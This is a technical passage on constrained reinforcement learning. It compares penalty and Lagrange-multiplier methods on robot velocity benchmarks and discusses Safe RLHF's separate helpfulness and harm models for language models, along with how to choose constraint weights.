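Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, increase the penalty as the policy approaches the limit instead of waiting for a violation. If the policy's cost is s below the limit, the weight on cost is 1/(τs), up to a maximum of τ. In the running example, the weight has to be 1, so s = 1/τ. With τ = 10, training would stop at x = 0.4, which avoids a violation but loses 20% of the achievable reward. A larger τ reduces this loss. (The method also gives a bonus for exploring near the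 limit, which this calculation ignores.)

The method was tested with six seeds on four velocity tasks, with each cost limit set at half the cost of an unconstrained agent. The table gives reward and cost for the method and three of the six baselines. IPO uses a logarithmic barrier, and EPO is the increasing penalty method of Gao and colleagues.

| Task and limit | IPO | EPO | TRPO-Lag | Yang and colleagues |
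|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 250 | 1,096, 247 | 1,119, 218 | 1,307, 259 | 1,342, 239 |
| Walker, 333 | 3,138, 344 | 2,672, 318 | 2,785, 295 | 3,572, 313 |
| Ant, 465 | 3,966, 505 | 2,975, 442 | 3,444, 467 | 3,752, 449 |
| HalfCheetah, 450 | 3,835, 476 | 2,680, 429 | 3,303, 515 | 3,747, 432 |

IPO earned the most reward on Ant and HalfCheetah, but it broke the limit on both. We can make the Ant comparison fairer by choosing between two policies at random for each episode, which averages both their rewards and their costs. Another baseline, APPO, earned 3,469 at a cost of 460. Using IPO's policy in 11% of episodes and APPO's in the rest would bring the cost to exactly 465 and the reward to about 3,524. The new method earned 6% more than that at a lower cost, so it still has a modest advantage on Ant in these data.

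Testing only one limit per task can also mislead, because a method that meets a strict limit may exceed a looser one. FOCOPS, which limits both cost and the size of each policy update, used at most 60% of the permitted cost on these four robots in the Safety-Gymnasium comparison, where the limit was 25. On three of the four, it exceeded the much looser limits that Yang and colleagues chose. The two studies used different code, but their results show why researchers should test several limits and plot reward against cost.

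### Helpfulness and harm in language models

Safe RLHF (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applies a min-max method to language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model is trained to score well with that reward model. Safe RLHF collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, then uses them to train one model of helpfulness reward and another of harmfulness cost. A learned multiplier sets the weight on cost.

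Dai and colleagues also tried a range of fixed weights. Very high and very low weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the weights in between still did worse than the learned multiplier.

This can't be explained by the corner problem in the running example. RLHF normally penalises the model for moving away from its starting version, π₀. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy for a given λ chooses answer y with probability proportional to

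π₀(y) · e^((r(y) − λc(y))/β)

With an entropy bonus, for example, each weight λ has exactly one best policy, which changes smoothly with λ. If some policy also meets the limit with room to spare, there is a fixed λ whose best policy solves the constrained problem. A learned multiplier helps by searching for this λ during training, whereas a designer who tries only a few values can miss it. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead calculates λ first and then trains the model once with that fixed weight.

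By 2026, researchers had also combined learned multipliers with GRPO. In the driving-plan experiment by Girgis and colleagues, the learned multipliers beat both sets of fixed weights.

Under a limit on average harm, very safe answers can offset a harmful one, because Safe RLHF's cost model gives harmless answers negative scores. For example, nine answers with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which satisfies a limit of zero.

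### Choosing a method for a task

For speed-limited robots, a PID-controlled multiplier is a reasonable first choice. These robots can usually reduce their cost gradually by slowing down, and most constrained methods meet the cost limit. In the Safety-Gymnasium comparison, CPPO-PID met it on all six velocity tasks and had the highest average reward of the five methods in the table above. FCPO and the early penalty of Yang and colleagues may do better, but so far the evidence for each comes from the researchers who developed it.

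The navigation results don't show that any one method is best overall. Costs are rarer in these tasks, layouts vary, and a method can meet the cost limit by barely moving. A designer would need to compare a few methods on the actual task, with several seeds and at equal cost. If the goal is hard to find, as in the two-room maze, better exploration may matter more than the choice of constraint method.

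For language models, a learned multiplier is a convenient way to find the weight. The evidence doesn't show that it beats a fixed weight chosen with the same amount of computation.

The same question is open for robots. A fair test would give every method the same total budget, including tuning runs, so ten trials of a fixed weight would be compared with one learned-multiplier run of the same total length. It would also report violations from all of those runs. None of the comparisons described here does this. They also measure accumulated cost rather than whether the robot returns to a target after a disturbance, so they don't compare the families of methods on stability.
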